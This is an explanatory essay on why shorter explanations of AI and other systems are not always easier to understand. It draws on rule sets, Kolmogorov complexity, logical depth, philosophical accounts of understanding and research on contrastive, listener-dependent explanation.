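# Why shorter explanations are not always easier to understand

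## What is the difference between a short explanation and an intelligible one?

An explanation of an AI system is anything given to a person to show why the system produced an output or how it works, such as a text, a set of rules, a diagram or a simplified model. Its length is a separate property from how easy it is to understand. Researchers who design explanations usually try to keep them short because they expect short ones to be easier to understand, and they are often right, but an explanation can become shorter without becoming any easier.

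A small example shows the gap. Suppose a courier firm delivers by bicycle unless a program picks another vehicle, and the firm gives its dispatcher the program's rules. Here they are, written out in full:

- If it is raining, snowing or windy, and the parcel is small, send a car.
- If it is raining, snowing or windy, and the parcel is medium-sized, send a van.
- If it is raining, snowing or windy, and the parcel is large, send a truck.

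And here are the same rules in shorthand:

- If it is raining, snowing or windy, the weather is rough.
- If the weather is rough and the parcel is small, send a car.
- If the weather is rough and the parcel is medium-sized, send a van.
- If the weather is rough and the parcel is large, send a truck.

If each condition and each outcome counts as one term, the shorthand version is shorter, with 13 terms against 15 for the written-out version. But on a snowy morning with a large parcel, the dispatcher needs only the last line of the written-out version. With the shorthand, they need two lines and must remember the word "rough" from one to the other. Someone who must memorize the rules might still prefer the shorthand because it states the weather condition only once. Replacing "rough" with "type C" would leave the count at 13, but the dispatcher would probably have to look up the definition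 more often.

Rules of this kind form a decision set, which *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines as a set of independent if-then rules. Because the rules are independent, a reader can scan for the one that fits the case and skip the others. The shorthand version loses some of this independence, because a reader cannot apply its last three lines without the first. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote decision sets in both styles for a series of experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, using imaginary aliens instead of couriers.

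### Size, intelligibility and faithfulness

The size of an explanation is a count of something in it, such as words, lines or terms, and anyone can make that count from the explanation alone. Its intelligibility is how well a given person, called the explainee, can grasp it and use it for a given task with a given amount of time and effort. In this case the explainee is the dispatcher. If a newcomer replaced the dispatcher, or the task changed from "choose a vehicle" to "memorise the policy", the intelligibility of the rules might change even though their size stayed the same.

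Faithfulness, a separate property, is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does. The two versions of the courier rules are equally faithful, since they give the same answer for every parcel in any weather. If the firm deleted the word "snowing" throughout, the rules would be shorter and a little easier to read, but wrong whenever it snowed. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* treats a closely related property as a crucial requirement for any explanation, because users without it risk being misled. A fair comparison between a long explanation and a short one has to hold faithfulness constant, or at least report how much the short one lost.

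The word "rough" in the shorthand version acts as a cognitive chunk, a group of items that a person handles as one unit. Narayanan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, though there are nine letters either way. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the term for the basic units of an explanation and ask about their form as well as their number. A unit might be a raw measurement, a concept such as "neurological disorder" that covers many diseases, or a prototype, a typical case that stands for a whole group. A prototype can contain far more information than a single measurement, and Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open whether people can handle similar numbers of each.

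### Counts of size can disagree

The example above also shows that there is no single measure of an explanation's size. The shorthand version has fewer terms but more lines, four instead of three, so the usual counts can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Researchers count different things depending on the kind of model. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) lists the leaves of a decision tree, the conjunctions in a rule set, and the connections in an artificial neural network as common counts. A decision tree is a branching diagram of questions, and its leaves are the final answers. For rule sets, researchers also count the rules, the conditions in each rule, or the conditions in the whole set. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish a decision set's vertical size, the number of lines, from its horizontal size, the number of terms in a line.

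Which of two real models is shorter can depend on whether one counts rules or conditions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives two lists of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from the same data with different scoring formulas. Each list identifies 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and flags no edible ones. One has 11 rules, nearly all with a single condition, for a total of 13 conditions. Its first rule requires only a foul odour and covers 2,160 mushrooms. The other has only seven rules but 35 conditions, and its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring.

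The explanation an algorithm produces depends on how it measures length. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier methods for finding the smallest decision set minimised the number of rules first and then the number of literals (elementary conditions). This often produced a few very large rules. They propose minimising the total size of the decision set instead, counting every literal.

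Even the total depends on what counts as one condition. Wang's *Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations* lets a single condition hold several values, which makes the rules more concise. If the courier firm's conditions are counted this way, "the weather is rain, snow or wind" is one condition. The written-out version then has nine terms and the shorthand version has 11, which reverses their ranking even though the wording of both is unchanged.

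Decision trees raise the same problem. Cicalese, Laber and Molinaro, in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, propose counting the attributes needed to explain a classification, alongside the familiar measures of tree size and leaf depth. If one branch tests a person's age five times, those tests add five levels of depth but only one attribute. Counting doesn't help to compare different kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask, for example, how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes.

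### Three things "understandable" can mean

Understanding, like size, can mean several things. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three notions that writers on machine learning often conflate, and define each as a comparison between two models.

The most concrete measure is comprehensibility. One model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain. This definition follows earlier work by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, and it lets experimenters measure comprehensibility. It covers only part of intelligibility, because it leaves out the time and effort a person needs to apply the model. The dispatcher might make no mistakes with either version of the courier rules and still take twice as long with one of them.

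One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. A model is more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. Fürnkranz and colleagues consider plausibility inherently subjective, so researchers have to ask people about it directly.

Their examples show that a model can have some of these properties and lack the rest. The rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, because a child could apply it without error, but it doesn't fit anything people know about weather. A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and also agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather. The same thing happened with rules that a program derived about the quality of life in cities. Users gave a high rating to the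 rule that a city which has hosted the Summer Olympics has a high quality of living. They gave a low rating to a rule based on the number of records made in the city and the number of companies there, although it was simple to apply and such a correlation is quite believable.

The extreme case is a model that always predicts the most common outcome. No explanation could be much shorter, and nobody could misapply it, but it would rarely satisfy someone who wanted to know why an outcome occurred.

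Fürnkranz and colleagues treat comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility as successive steps, because people must comprehend a model before they can check it against their knowledge, and a model that contradicts their knowledge will not seem plausible. On that view, comprehensibility can occur alone but the other two cannot. As worded, however, the definitions allow each of the other two to occur alone. A medical decision tree with thousands of nodes might be only justifiable. If its estimated risk never falls as blood pressure rises, a program could verify that the tree is consistent with this piece of medical knowledge, and many others like it, although no doctor could work through the whole tree or would care to accept it. A page of technical reasoning might be only plausible to a patient who accepts it on a specialist's word, though she could not apply it to another patient and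 it contradicts what she believed before. This second case doesn't seem rare.

A practical reason to prefer the looser reading is that acceptance and use must be defined separately before an experiment can test whether people can use the explanations they accept. In their own experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues measured acceptance by having people choose between a longer and a shorter rule.

### Why researchers settled on size

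Many researchers measure interpretability by counting, and they have good reasons. The simplest is that a computer can count the conditions in a rule set instantly, while a study with people takes time, money and often the approval of an ethics board. Size is therefore a convenient proxy for intelligibility.

An algorithm can also optimise a proxy of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers have written down a formula for interpretability, they are left with an optimisation problem, though often a hard one. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Interpretable Classification Rule Mining, an algorithm designed to maximise comprehensibility by minimising the number of rules and conditions. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues rewards accuracy together with several countable properties, including few rules, few conditions and little overlap between rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not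 object to proxies, provided that someone has first tested them with people.

The remaining reason to prefer simplicity applies whether or not anyone reads the model: it protects against overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then fails on new cases. Suppose a program has records of 1,000 customers and writes one very specific rule for each. As long as customers with identical records behaved the same way, the rules will fit all 1,000 perfectly but be useless for predicting what the next customer will do. A preference for fewer and shorter rules prevents this. Shorter rules also tend to cover more examples, which makes the estimates of their accuracy more reliable. Because there are fewer simple theories than complex ones, a simple theory is also less likely to fit the data by chance.

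The principle of minimum description length turns this preference into arithmetic. Description length is the number of symbols or bits that it takes to state something in a fixed language. The principle says to choose the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of the data D once the model is known. An empty model costs nothing in the first part of the sum, but all of the data then has to go into the second. A model that reproduces the data perfectly brings the second part down to nothing and may be enormous itself. The best model usually lies somewhere in between.

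This is a sound argument for using small models to predict new data, but it doesn't show that people can follow them. Even for prediction, Fürnkranz and colleagues cite several cases in which the more complex theory performed better. Because researchers used the same penalty on size for both prediction and intelligibility, they had little reason to ask whether it served both equally well.

In 2000, the machine-learning researcher Michael Pazzani complained, in a passage that Fürnkranz and colleagues quote, that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". He added that no study had shown size to be the only factor either. This lack of evidence did not show that size is irrelevant, and some studies since then have found that people coped better with smaller models. Pazzani's second point has held up better. In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible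 classifiers, Alex Freitas compared several types of model and described several drawbacks of using size as the only measure. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) takes up his criticism and warns that algorithms which reduce comprehensibility to complexity can produce over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

None of these critics denies that a very large explanation is harder to understand than a very small one. Narayanan and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine a person finding a decision tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five, in any reasonable sense of the word. They are surely right, although the difficulty also depends on the task. In a well-balanced tree of 5,000 nodes with two branches at each question, a person can classify a single case by answering about a dozen questions, but understanding the whole tree means taking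 in about 2,500 different endings. The tree of five nodes has three endings, which most people could keep in mind at once. Almost any measure would detect the difference between these two trees, but that doesn't settle whether a tree of nine nodes is harder than a tree of seven, or whether two extra lines make an explanation harder to follow than two extra terms. Narayanan and colleagues argue that questions such as "how sparse?" and "how long?" need experiments with people.

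## How can a shorter explanation take more work to understand?

Cutting useless words from an explanation saves time, but writers often cut something the reader needs and will have to get some other way. They commonly do this by replacing a long passage with a name, skipping steps, or switching to a denser notation.

### Replacing a passage with a name

Suppose a telephone health line uses a program to decide which callers should speak to a nurse immediately. Five of the program's rules contain the condition "(cough or fever) and night", each time with some other condition such as the caller's age. The repeated condition has three terms, so writing it out five times takes 15 terms. If the health line names it "night illness", the definition takes four terms: the name and the three terms it stands for. Using the name once in each of the five rules brings the total to nine. A nurse who already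 knows the name can skip the definition and read only five terms.

A new nurse who wants to check a single case now has to read two lines instead of one, like the courier firm's dispatcher. She reads five terms, the name and the four terms of its definition, instead of the three in the written-out version. The table shows how many terms she must read as she checks more rules, if she looks up the definition once and remembers it.

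| Rules checked | Written out | Named, new nurse | Named, experienced nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 5 |

With two rules, she reads as many terms with the definition as without it. With three or more, she reads fewer. If she forgets the definition every time, it never saves her any reading, because she has to read five terms for each rule instead of three. Counting terms also leaves out the effort of finding the right line and keeping her place, which Narayanan and colleagues measured by timing readers.

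If a condition has m terms and occurs n times, writing it out every time takes mn terms. Defining a name for it takes m + 1 terms and using the name takes n more, so the name shortens the rules whenever (m − 1)(n − 1) is greater than 2. An algorithm that minimises total size would introduce a name in every such case, because the formula doesn't account for whether the reader knows the name or how many of the rules they will need.

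### Skipping steps and condensing the notation

Suppose a father rings the health line at 2 a.m. about his son's fever, and the program puts him through to a nurse. A full explanation would say that the boy has a fever, so "cough or fever" is true, that 2 a.m. counts as night, and that the rule applies because both parts are true. A shorter one is "He has a fever and it is 2 a.m." Someone who knows the rules can fill in the rest at once, but the father can't tell from the short version whether a cough would have had the same effect, or whether he would have reached a nurse at noon. He can try to work this out, or he can trust the answer, which takes no effort but won't help him predict what the program will do next time.

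The health line could also write the condition as (C∨F)∧N, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". This still has three terms, but seven characters instead of 26. A logician might prefer it because it shows the structure of the condition at a glance. Most other people would have to translate it back into words, and they would need a key, since C could stand for chills or cough.

### The shortest possible description

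A branch of mathematics called algorithmic information theory studies how short a description can get. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, credit its discovery to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who worked independently in the 1960s. Its central quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x:

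K_U(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because they follow no pattern and a program would have to list them nearly in full. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the physicist Charles Bennett compares the different programs that output x to alternative explanations of the same phenomenon.

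Kolmogorov also defined a conditional version, in which the computer has some information b to start with:

K_U(x | b) = min{ |p| : U(p, b) = x }

To apply this to readers, let x be everything the writer wants to get across and b be what the reader already knows. K(x | b) is then the length of the shortest message from which that reader could, in principle, recover x. The experienced nurse's b includes the definition of "night illness" and the new nurse's doesn't, so the same rules take five terms to state for the experienced nurse and nine for the new one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also measures the length of an explanation relative to a background theory.

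The words "in principle" matter here for three reasons. A computer reads all of b without forgetting any of it, which no nurse can do. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finally, the definition ignores how long the computer takes to produce x.

### "Shortest" depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer U, or equivalently on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two universal computers U and V of the standard kind, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

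|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that lets U run programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program that produces x on V gives a program that produces x on U and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so c need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter, whatever x is.

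Such a constant hardly matters when x is very long. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's 1965 estimate that reasonable choices of computer would give results differing by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number.

Most explanations are much shorter than *War and Peace*. The condition "(cough or fever) and night" has 26 characters, or 208 bits at eight bits per character. A difference of a few hundred bits would be negligible in a novel, but it is longer than this entire condition. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) compares the constant to the length of a compiler, a program that translates one programming language into another, and notes that it can be arbitrarily large in practice. The theorem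 therefore doesn't determine which of two explanations, each a few lines long, is simpler.

One can make almost any description the shortest by choosing the language to suit it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) starts with a language in which a long program prints the string s. It then defines a second language that is identical except for one very short command that runs the whole program, so s has a very short description in the second language. By the same naming trick, the health line could call its entire rule book "Plan B". Those two words would be enough for staff who had learned the rule book, but everyone else would still need it. The 2008 paper regards such languages as artificial and considers whether natural programming languages might differ by only small constants. But professions do invent short names for the long things they often need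 to say, and an outsider has to learn those names before the brevity helps.

### The time it takes to unfold a description

The shortest program for a string can take a very long time to run. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) contrasts it with a program that contains the string and prints it. The printing program is about as long as the string, but it finishes quickly.

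Bennett's logical depth measures this running time. In his definition, as given in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008), the depth of x is the time a universal computer needs to generate x from a program at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Without this allowance of s bits, a tiny change in x or in the computer might change which program is shortest and make the running time jump. The allowance must be small, because a large one would admit the program that just prints x and make everything look shallow.

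A deep string has a short description that takes a long computation to unfold, and no description of nearly the same length produces it quickly. Depth is different from Kolmogorov complexity. The million coin tosses have high complexity but little depth, because their shortest program is more or less the printing program. The alternating digits have little of either.

A slightly shorter program can take vastly longer to run. Antunes and colleagues use a closely related definition, in which s limits how far the program itself can be compressed. They prove that for some infinite sequence of ever longer strings, raising s by one bit reduces the running time from one that grows faster than any computable function to one that grows at a computable rate. Nothing suggests that everyday explanations differ this much, but no computable formula can give a general upper limit on how much time saving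 one bit may add.

Another measure, Levin complexity, accounts for both length and time by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the logarithm is to base 2, making a program one bit shorter offsets doubling its running time. Making it 20 bits shorter offsets running it about a million times as long, though few human readers would accept so much extra time for so small a cut in length.

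A Sudoku shows the same trade on a human scale. The puzzle is a grid of 81 cells with digits already in some of them, and the solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9. According to *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (2026), puzzles often give 30 to 35 per cent of the cells as clues, but 17 clues can be enough to leave only one solution. McGuire (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, settled that 16 never are. Here are three ways to describe the same completed grid:

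- Listing the whole grid takes 81 digits and leaves the reader nothing to work out.
- Listing 17 clues takes 51 digits, with two digits for the position of each clue and one for its value. The reader has to work out the other 64 cells.
- Giving the grid's number in an agreed list of all valid grids takes at most 22 digits, since there are about 6.67 × 10²¹ of them. Hardly anyone could turn that number back into a grid without a computer.

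All three descriptions determine the grid completely, but the reader has to do more work to fill it in from a shorter one. A completed grid is not especially deep in Bennett's sense, though, because a computer can solve an ordinary Sudoku in a fraction of a second. The number of clues is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because two puzzles with 17 clues can require quite different reasoning.

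A completed grid is only an answer, whereas a proof is meant to show why something is true. Take the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n from 2 upwards. If n is 4, for example, n³ − n is 60. Here are two proofs:

- **Short proof:** n³ − n = 6 × C(n + 1, 3).
- **Longer proof:** n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 6.

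In the short proof, C(n + 1, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n + 1 things. That has to be a whole number, so anyone who knows the symbol and its formula can see immediately that the theorem is true. Anyone else has to look up the symbol, find that it equals (n + 1) × n × (n − 1) / 6, multiply this out, and see why it matters that the result is a whole number. The longer proof requires only school arithmetic, though it also skips some steps, such as multiplying out the three numbers. A version that derived every step from the axioms of arithmetic would be far longer, and probably harder to follow than either proof.

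### Is understanding itself a kind of compression?

Some philosophers nevertheless regard understanding as a kind of shortening. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that to understand something is to compress information about it into a form the mind can use. Just after cramming for an exam, one of his logic students may be able to recite a derivation of De Morgan's laws, two basic laws of logic, in 20 or 30 steps. Wilkenfeld has not memorised that derivation, but he can rebuild it fairly easily from the basic facts, rules and heuristics he remembers.

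By his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. The context determines what kind of information is useful, and the person must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

Wilkenfeld's definition concerns the compact representation in a person's head, not the length of the explanation on the page, so it can hold even though many readers would find the shorter versions in the examples above harder. The definition also requires a process for unfolding that representation. The new nurse who reads "night illness" has a very compact representation, but she can't generate anything from it until she finds out what the term means, so on this account she doesn't yet understand the rule. She might also need a long explanation to form a compact representation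 of her own, just as a student may need many pages of exercises before they can rebuild a derivation from a few rules.

Wilkenfeld is careful to exclude compression that people can't use. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, a computer can store it more economically by exploiting the pattern, but remembering the pattern would not help a person to understand the proof. He discusses a similar problem with the Sheffer stroke, a single logical symbol, written |, that means "not both" and can replace "and", "or" and "not". In 1993 Paul Humphreys argued that systems of logic that use the stroke are more unified than ordinary ones but much less conducive to understanding. Using only strokes, one can write the health line's condition as

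(((C|C)|(F|F))|N)|(((C|C)|(F|F))|N)

The vocabulary now has only one logical symbol, but the condition has ten letters instead of three, and few people could say what it means without taking it apart. Wilkenfeld agrees with Humphreys about the stroke because, he argues, most people can only memorise such a system by brute force. A fellow student of his once memorised an entire proof about one, and Wilkenfeld writes that the student would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle.

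The account handles time less well, because it ranks people by how much they can generate and from how little, regardless of how long they take. Wilkenfeld has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 and can also work it out by repeated addition. He argues, reasonably, that having the table in memory doesn't count against his understanding. But the memorised table is also faster, which matters a great deal to someone who has to multiply all day, and the definition doesn't count that speed in his favour unless the context makes speed part of what is useful.

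He also remarks that the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. The invariance theorem supports this claim for large bodies of data, but an explanation of a few lines is not rich enough. So his thesis is compatible with the examples in which shortening did harm, but it gives no reason to expect that readers will understand more from a shorter text.

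### When cutting should do no harm

Shortening an explanation should help when the writer cuts only material that the reader could do the task just as well without, and leaves the vocabulary and steps unchanged. Suppose the health line's condition had been "(cough or fever) and night and (night or weekend)". The last bracket is true whenever "night" is true, so it never affects the outcome. Deleting it reduces the condition from five terms to three without giving the reader a new word to learn or a gap to fill.

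The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose work Wilkenfeld discusses, similarly holds that a good explanation of an event leaves out whatever made no difference to whether it occurred. For example, Rasputin drowned after someone threw him into a river. He had also eaten poisoned teacakes but survived the poison, so an explanation of his death can leave it out.

A more general condition also covers cuts that do add some work. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, developed it for explanations of neural networks. They separate the cost of describing a system's parts and connections from the cost of interpreting those parts in human terms. On their criterion, rewriting a description makes the explanation more concise overall only if

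saving in description ≥ added cost of interpretation

Cutting unnecessary material saves the reader work without adding any. A new name can also shorten an explanation, but the reader has to learn what it means, so whether it saves work overall depends on the reader. It does for the new nurse who checks five rules and remembers the definition, but not for one who checks a single rule. Gauderis and colleagues treat the effort of interpretation as subjective, and they note that researchers have had more success in shortening descriptions than in making them easier to interpret.

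A writer who wants to cut only unnecessary material has to know what the reader will do with the explanation. A nurse who only has to apply the night condition doesn't need the reason for it until someone rings at nine on a bright summer evening and she has to decide whether that counts as night. An example that an experienced nurse would skip may be the only thing that shows a new nurse how to read the brackets.

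## Why does intelligibility depend on the person being addressed?

An explanation answers a particular person's question and relies on what that person already knows, so when two people read the same words, only one of them may learn what they needed to know. For example, a nurse may wonder whether nine on a bright summer evening counts as night, a question that her colleagues on the 2 a.m. shift never have to ask.

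In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) give the example of Alice, who comes back from a work trip with a tan. When her friend Bob asks why, she says, "I was just in Rome!" Bob works out for himself that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. But if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew that she had been there, the same five words leave him as puzzled as before.

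### Answering "why this and not that?"

The computer scientist Tim Miller thought that designers of explainable AI relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argued that the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help a layperson. So in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), he surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other.

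One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

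Miller's running example is a program that identifies small animals in pictures. Here is part of the simplified table of features that he gives for it:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture as a beetle and a user asks why. A full answer lists all five features. If she had expected a fly, though, "it has two eyes, and a fly has five" is a shorter and better answer, because with the full list she would have to compare the beetle with a fly feature by feature to find that only the number of eyes differs. "It has six legs" is equally short but useless to her, although it would satisfy someone who had expected a spider.

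A contrastive answer can be short without leaving a gap because the user, by naming the foil, has shown which part of the model she doesn't understand. The program therefore has less to explain. Lipton adds that the explainer also needs to know less, only what differs between the two cases and not every cause of the fact.

People often ask "why is this a beetle?" without stating the foil. Lipton shows that a complete answer to "why a beetle and not something else?" would still have to give all the causes, so reading the question that way doesn't help. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. For example, a program that assesses the risk of glaucoma could compare a patient with typical people who did not receive the diagnosis.

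Some questions may have no foil. Miller writes at one point that people request only contrastive explanations, but his review cites two philosophers, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who argue that people simply curious about how a fact fits into the world want an unbroken chain of causes. A user who wants to learn how the program sorts animals in general needs the whole table, and the remark about two eyes won't help her much when the next picture shows a bee.

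### Choosing which causes to mention

Miller also found that people rarely give or expect all the causes of an event, and usually select one or two. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment with a story about a Mr Jones, who drives through a yellow light and dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but when another psychologist, Denis Hilton, drew its causal chain, it had more than 20 events and 30 causes.

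The selection depends partly on what is unusual. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine belonging to Mr Jones's family and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read that he took an unusual route home that day tended to wish he hadn't. Those who had read that he took his normal route but left early more often wished he had left at the usual time. The selection also depends on point of view. When asked to identify with the teenager's family instead, people more often imagined the teenager acting differently.

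People tend to leave out of an explanation what they think the listener already knows. Most people would think "because of faulty seals" a better answer to why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", even though, by Miller's account, the oxygen is a known cause and the seals only a likely one. Hilton's explanation is that speakers assume everyone knows about the oxygen, which is there at every launch. The short answer therefore works for most adults, but a child who doesn't know that fuel needs oxygen to burn may need a longer one that includes this fact.

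### How much to say

Hilton points out that "to explain" is a three-place verb: someone explains something to someone. He concludes that an explanation is a kind of conversation and has to follow its rules. The philosopher Paul Grice had set out such rules in the 1970s. Speakers should tell the truth, stay relevant, and give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. Grice also asked speakers to be brief and to avoid obscurity, which he listed as separate requirements.

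The amount of information the purpose requires changes as the conversation goes on. Miller notes that a program that explains itself must keep track of what it has already told the user. He expects people to need less explanation the longer they use a system, because they learn how it behaves and it surprises them less often. A program that explains every decision unprompted may become a distraction. If he is right, an explanation that was the right length for a nurse in her first week will be too long for her a few months later. Experiments on expertise can test this prediction.

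Most of this evidence comes from people explaining everyday events to each other, and Miller applies it to machines by analogy. He also warns that fitting an explanation to the listener has a danger, because designers who mainly want people to trust a system may benefit from giving a less likely explanation that is more convincing. Such an explanation might be very short, but it would be less faithful. Intelligibility depends on the listener's purpose, which may differ from the explainer's.

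### Is there one explanation for everybody?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the listener belongs in a theory of explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that context determines which alternatives the question concerns and what sort of answer is relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else, or why the apple and not some other food. Van Fraassen also borrows Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a death on the road, which a physician might attribute to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to a defective brake, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning.

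Critics replied that van Fraassen never said what makes an answer relevant, so anything might explain anything in a suitable context. Harding and colleagues think the Hanson example has a simpler solution. All four people cite parts of the same causal story, and each picks the part that their usual audience can use. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help, even though she is a physician.

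Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the scientists using it. He defines intelligibility as the value scientists see in the qualities of a theory that help them use it, and qualities that help one group may not help another with different training. By his test, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. In the kinetic theory, for example, a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who can picture them will see that heating the gas in a sealed container makes them strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. The gas law PV = nRT gives the same result in five letters. A reader who is good at algebra will see the result in the formula immediately, but many people who can picture the molecules would learn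 nothing from it.

Carl Hempel, whose *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* appeared in 1965, would have considered most of this irrelevant. To him, a scientific explanation is an argument that derives the fact from general laws and particular conditions, and its soundness doesn't depend on who reads it. He accepted that explaining can also mean making something plain to someone, and that an account may do this for one person and fail for another, but he considered this a separate, pragmatic matter. He wanted a concept of explanation that, like that of mathematical proof, makes no mention of particular people. Michael Strevens holds a similar view today. In a passage quoted by Harding and colleagues, he compares a philosopher of explanation who studies communication to an astronomer who studies how the atmosphere distorts starlight in order to see the stars more clearly.

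The two sides disagree less about length than they seem to. The short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 is valid for every reader, as Hempel would insist, but it makes the theorem plain only to those who know the notation. Hempel set intelligibility aside as pragmatic, and he agreed that it is relative to a person. The two sides still disagree about whether it is possible to identify the explanation first and adapt it to a listener afterwards. Mr Jones's accident suggests that this is difficult, since its full causal history is too long to give to anyone and something has to determine which part to tell.

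### Putting the listener first

Harding and colleagues propose that the listener's needs determine it, and they build a formal model on this idea. Bob has asked why something happened. He has in mind several ways the world might be, each with a probability, and he faces a decision whose payoff depends on which of them is real. When Alice answers "because of X", he rules out every possibility in which X was not a cause, and then does whatever looks best. Alice can predict this, so she chooses the message m that gives the highest value of

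usefulness of m to Bob − cost of m

An explanation's usefulness is the payoff the explainer expects Bob, the listener, to get from it, and its cost is the effort of producing it and taking it in. An explanation is good to the extent that Bob can expect to do better with it than without it. If he has no practical decision to make, the model uses a game in which he scores points by knowing what to change to alter the outcome.

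They use the model to show that a longer message can be the better one. Bob comes home to find that someone has been drinking his milk. He knows that it was Charlie, Dana or both, and he asks Alice, another housemate, why his milk is gone. He wants to confront whoever took it and nobody else, which gives these payoffs:

| Bob confronts | Only Charlie took it | Only Dana took it | Both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
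| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that both of them took it, and that Bob initially thinks the three possibilities are equally likely. If Alice says "Charlie took it" and Bob reads nothing more into her words, he can rule out only that Dana acted alone. Confronting Charlie alone and confronting both now each have an expected payoff of half a point, and if he picks between them at random, he will be right half the time. If she says "Charlie and Dana each took it", he will confront both and get the full point. The extra words are worth half a point to him, so Alice should say them unless their burden outweighs that gain. The exact numbers are arbitrary, as Harding and colleagues say, but any similar payoffs would give the same pattern.

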